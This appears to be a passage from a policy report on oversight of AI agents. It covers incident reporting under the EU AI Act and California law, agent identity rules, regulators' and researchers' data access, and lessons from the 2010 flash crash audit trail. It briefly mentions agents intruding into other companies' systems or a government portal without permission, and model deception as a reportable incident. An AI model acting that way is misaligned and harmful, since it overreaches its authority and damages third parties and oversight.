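The AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk systems and takes effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation page, which offered a draft reporting template, also gave August 2026. The Omnibus kept that date but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 applies to almost nothing until December 2027.

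The other duty already binds developers of the most capable general-purpose models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires these developers to document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. Under the Act, the term covers only grave outcomes, including death, serious damage to health or property, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A false tip in a spam folder is very unlikely to qualify, but an intrusion into another company's systems might, depending on the damage.

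Many of the 2026 incidents also happened during tests. The Act exempts testing before a system or model goes on the market, but under the Commission's guidelines this exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether the exemption covers a test that reached the real internet by mistake.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to CalMatters (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that large developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if someone is in imminent danger. According to the National Law Review, these incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone and deception by a model that materially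 increases catastrophic risk. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

The deadline wouldn't have shortened the 72 days that passed before Anthropic noticed the Philadelphia tip, because it is counted from discovery. The law probably doesn't cover the tip anyway, since nobody was hurt.

The public will learn little from these reports. The California Legislature's statute exempts them from the state's public records law, and CalMatters notes that even lawmakers may receive redacted copies. From 1 January 2027, the state will publish anonymised yearly summaries. Members of the public can also report incidents, presumably including people at a company that an agent has broken into. If both developers and victims reported incidents, the state would have the two lists it needs to estimate how many went unnoticed.

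Neither law requires anyone to tell the affected service, but EU data protection law offers a model for such a duty. A company that leaks personal data normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A similar rule for agents would have addressed OpenAI's delay in Australia much more directly than a report to the AI Office.

### Identity rules and guidance elsewhere

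Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, compared rules in five jurisdictions and found no federal law on AI identity in the United States. State laws have mostly dealt with a company's AI talking to a consumer. A Washington law that takes effect in January 2027 requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are automated (Mondaq, *Washington State Enacts First-of-Its-Kind Chatbot Disclosure Law*). An Illinois bill on chatbots and agents that might mislead customers failed, according to Steptoe's June 2026 tracker of state bills. Neither the law nor the bill concerns a consumer's agent visiting a company.

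China has gone furthest in planning a general system. Guidelines from May 2026 cover digital identities for agents and declarations of what they can do, which Geopolitechs interprets as preparation for an internet where AI systems deal directly with one another. In the passage translated in Coinlive's *China's first agent policy is introduced*, the guidelines propose only exploring a registration platform where people could look up an agent's developer, which isn't yet a duty to register. The guidelines do support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, according to Sinocism's translation.

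In the United States, the work most directly relevant to delegation comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency whose standards are generally voluntary for companies. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to show businesses how to identify agents and control what they may do. The project would look at logs that trace an action to the agent and then to the person who delegated the authority, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. NIST (2026) also asked for comments on non-repudiation, which means a party can't later deny what it did.

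The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a conference session for 10 November. Otsuka and colleagues still class the paper as "directional" because it offers no guidance on implementation.

| Document | What it asks for | Of whom | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on Article 50, July 2026 | That agents tell people what they are and for whom they act | Providers of agents | No, but Article 50 is |
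| Chinese guidelines on agents, May 2026 | Research on registration and identity; common standards | Mainly public bodies and industry | No general duty to register |
| NIST concept paper, February 2026 | Comments on identifying, authorising and auditing agents | Businesses and technical experts | No |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI, January 2026 | Limits on risk, human accountability, technical controls, responsible use | Organisations that deploy agents | No |
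| Advice from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, 2026 | Compliance with consumer law when an agent deals with customers | Businesses that use agents | No, but consumer law is |

Under the British advice, a business is responsible for what its agent tells customers, much as it is for what its staff say. In January 2026, the UK's data protection regulator also published a study of agents that explores privacy risks but sets no new rules.

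### What a regulator can demand from an operator

The Omnibus gave the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. This should cover agents such as OpenAI's dots. National authorities generally remain responsible for an agent that a small company builds on someone else's model. The AI Office can demand information, inspect premises, copy records and order a company to explain its system or retain data. A company that defies a formal order risks a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it does not comply.

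The AI Office may use the information it collects only to enforce the AI Act. If it obtained records of agents struggling with a shop's cancellation page, it couldn't simply hand them to a consumer authority. That authority would have to rely on its own powers, which are often broad. Consumer authorities in the EU can demand relevant data from any company, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to describe their practices even when it doesn't suspect a violation. In September 2025, the FTC sent such orders about companion chatbots to seven companies.

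Regulators can often obtain the operator's records if they know which operator to ask and the records still exist. An order to retain data can't recover screenshots the operator has already deleted. It can also override users' wishes. In 2025 an American court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, and the order stayed in force for more than four months.

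### What researchers can obtain

Researchers have no such powers over operators, but the EU's Digital Services Act gives them rights against very large platforms and search engines, which the Commission designates and which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, a researcher can apply to a national regulator for access to a platform's internal data. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding and protect the data. The project must study systemic risks in the EU, which include harm to consumer protection. If the regulator approves, the platform must provide the data, though it can ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets.

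Amazon's store is one of the designated platforms, so a research team could ask Amazon how many customers each month gave up trying to cancel a subscription, and how many of those visits it attributed to agents. The second figure would include Amazon's errors in detecting agents. Article 40 also gives a wider group of researchers access to publicly visible platform data, such as public posts, but a private agent's tasks produce little such data.

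The operator's records would be more useful, and the largest assistants meet the size threshold. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025. But an assistant must also fit one of the Act's definitions. Under the Act, a search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites, and a platform stores information for its users and spreads it to the public. ChatGPT's search feature fits the first definition quite well, but an agent that logs in to a shop and buys a kettle for one person fits neither. The Omnibus states that some AI systems are expected to qualify as very large platforms or search engines, or to be part of one, but it doesn't extend Article 40 to agents in general, so a researcher might get data about a chatbot's searches but not about its purchases.

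Even a clear right can take years to enforce. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### What stock markets did after the flash crash

Financial regulators faced a version of this problem in 2010. On 6 May, an investment firm used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on an American share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the program tried to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. During one 14-second stretch, these firms bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The program responded to software reselling the same contracts as if that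 trading were real demand, much as a retailer might respond to product views from agents.

Within minutes, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points on the day. Prices recovered after an automatic five-second pause in the futures market, but before they did, more than 20,000 trades in other securities took place at absurd prices, some as low as a penny. Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their full reconstruction on 30 September, 147 days later. Exchanges and brokers kept records in different formats, and no system traced an order across markets to the customer behind it. The report didn't mention Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom American prosecutors charged in 2015 with manipulating the futures market that day. People still dispute how much he contributed to the crash.

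The SEC responded by requiring a Consolidated Audit Trail. Brokers and exchanges report every order for American shares and options, along with each change, cancellation and sale, by the next morning. A code links orders to a customer, even across several brokers. The trail leaves out futures, the market where the 2010 crash began. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012, but brokers began reporting only in 2020, and the customer database wasn't fully working until 2024. By then the central system cost more than $200 million a year, several times the original estimate.

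The audit trail has still proved useful. When small investors rushed to buy shares in the retailer GameStop in January 2021, SEC staff could count the accounts that traded the stock each day. The number rose from fewer than 10,000 at the start of the month to almost 900,000 on 27 January. A count of trades alone couldn't have shown whether many people were trading or a few were trading very often. Website operators have the same problem when agents visit. But the staff took nearly nine months to publish their report.

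Much of the opposition concerns privacy. Early plans would have put investors' social security numbers in the database, and critics feared that hackers or curious officials could find them there. The SEC dropped the numbers in 2020, and in February 2025 it also stopped requiring most individual investors' names, addresses and years of birth. Regulators who need a name can ask the broker. The plaintiffs in a 2024 lawsuit argue that collecting everyone's trades without suspicion of wrongdoing is still unconstitutional. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's arrangement for sharing the costs, and the SEC's new leadership began to review the whole system.

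Since January 2018, the EU has required investment firms to identify, in their reports to regulators, the person or algorithm that made an investment decision and the one that carried it out. The two can differ, just as company A's assistant might choose a kettle and company B's agent might order it. Each firm assigns its own codes to its algorithms, so a regulator can group one algorithm's trades but has to ask the firm what the algorithm was meant to do.

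Only the regulator sees these codes, so the other party to a trade can't use them to turn the algorithm away. This avoids the risk of refusal, which is the main reason operators have for hiding their agents from shops.

Something similar could work for the earlier example of the cancellation page, where agents made 600 of the 2,000 attempts and lowered the recorded share of people giving up to 28%. If operators confidentially reported those 600 attempts to a consumer authority, it could subtract them and find the true rate of 40% (560 of 1,400 people). If they reported only 400, the estimate would be 35%, still much closer to the true rate than 28%. The shop wouldn't learn which visits came from agents, and the users would remain anonymous to the authority.

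The comparison with finance has limits. Brokers need a licence and trade through a small number of markets, so regulators know who should report. But reports from ag
ents' operators would miss agents that people build themselves.

### The case against mandates

Surveillance is the most serious objection. An audit trail for agents would cover much more of people's lives than one for share trading, including what they read, which medicines they order and which subscriptions they can no longer afford. A national register of agents, which China is exploring, could help a government find the user behind an unwelcome request. The best reply is to limit access to those who need it, as Chan and colleagues proposed. Totals are enough to correct the cancellation rate, and the operator can keep the log that would settle a customer's dispute until the customer or a court asks for it. But the log could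 still be stolen, and the risk grows the longer it is stored.

Critics also worry about small developers. Storage needn't cost much. Suppose an operator has a million users, each user's agent takes 20 actions a day, and each action adds a 2-kilobyte log entry. Six months of logs would fill about 7.3 terabytes, which at $20 per terabyte would cost less than $150 a month. Adding a 200-kilobyte screenshot to every action would raise the bill to nearly $15,000 a month. Legal advice, security and staff to answer requests would probably cost a small company more than storing the text logs. California avoids this burden by exempting companies below $500 million in revenue from its heavier duties, but a small company's agent can also break into a government portal. A lighter duty, such as keeping text logs and a working contact address, might suit small operators better than a full exemption.

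The third objection is that lawmakers would be writing standards into law too early. Otsuka and colleagues found that no standard covers an agent's identity from creation to retirement, and that nobody has solved accountability when one agent delegates to another. They don't think more engineering effort alone will close these gaps. The format of one line in Web Bot Auth changed as recently as September, so a law that prescribed the earlier format would already be out of date. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules, partly because standards were late, also supports the objection.

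It is much weaker against duties that don't depend on a new protocol. A legislature could require operators to keep an audit trail and let them choose the format. A duty to tell a service within a few days that an agent has entered its systems without permission would need no technical standard.
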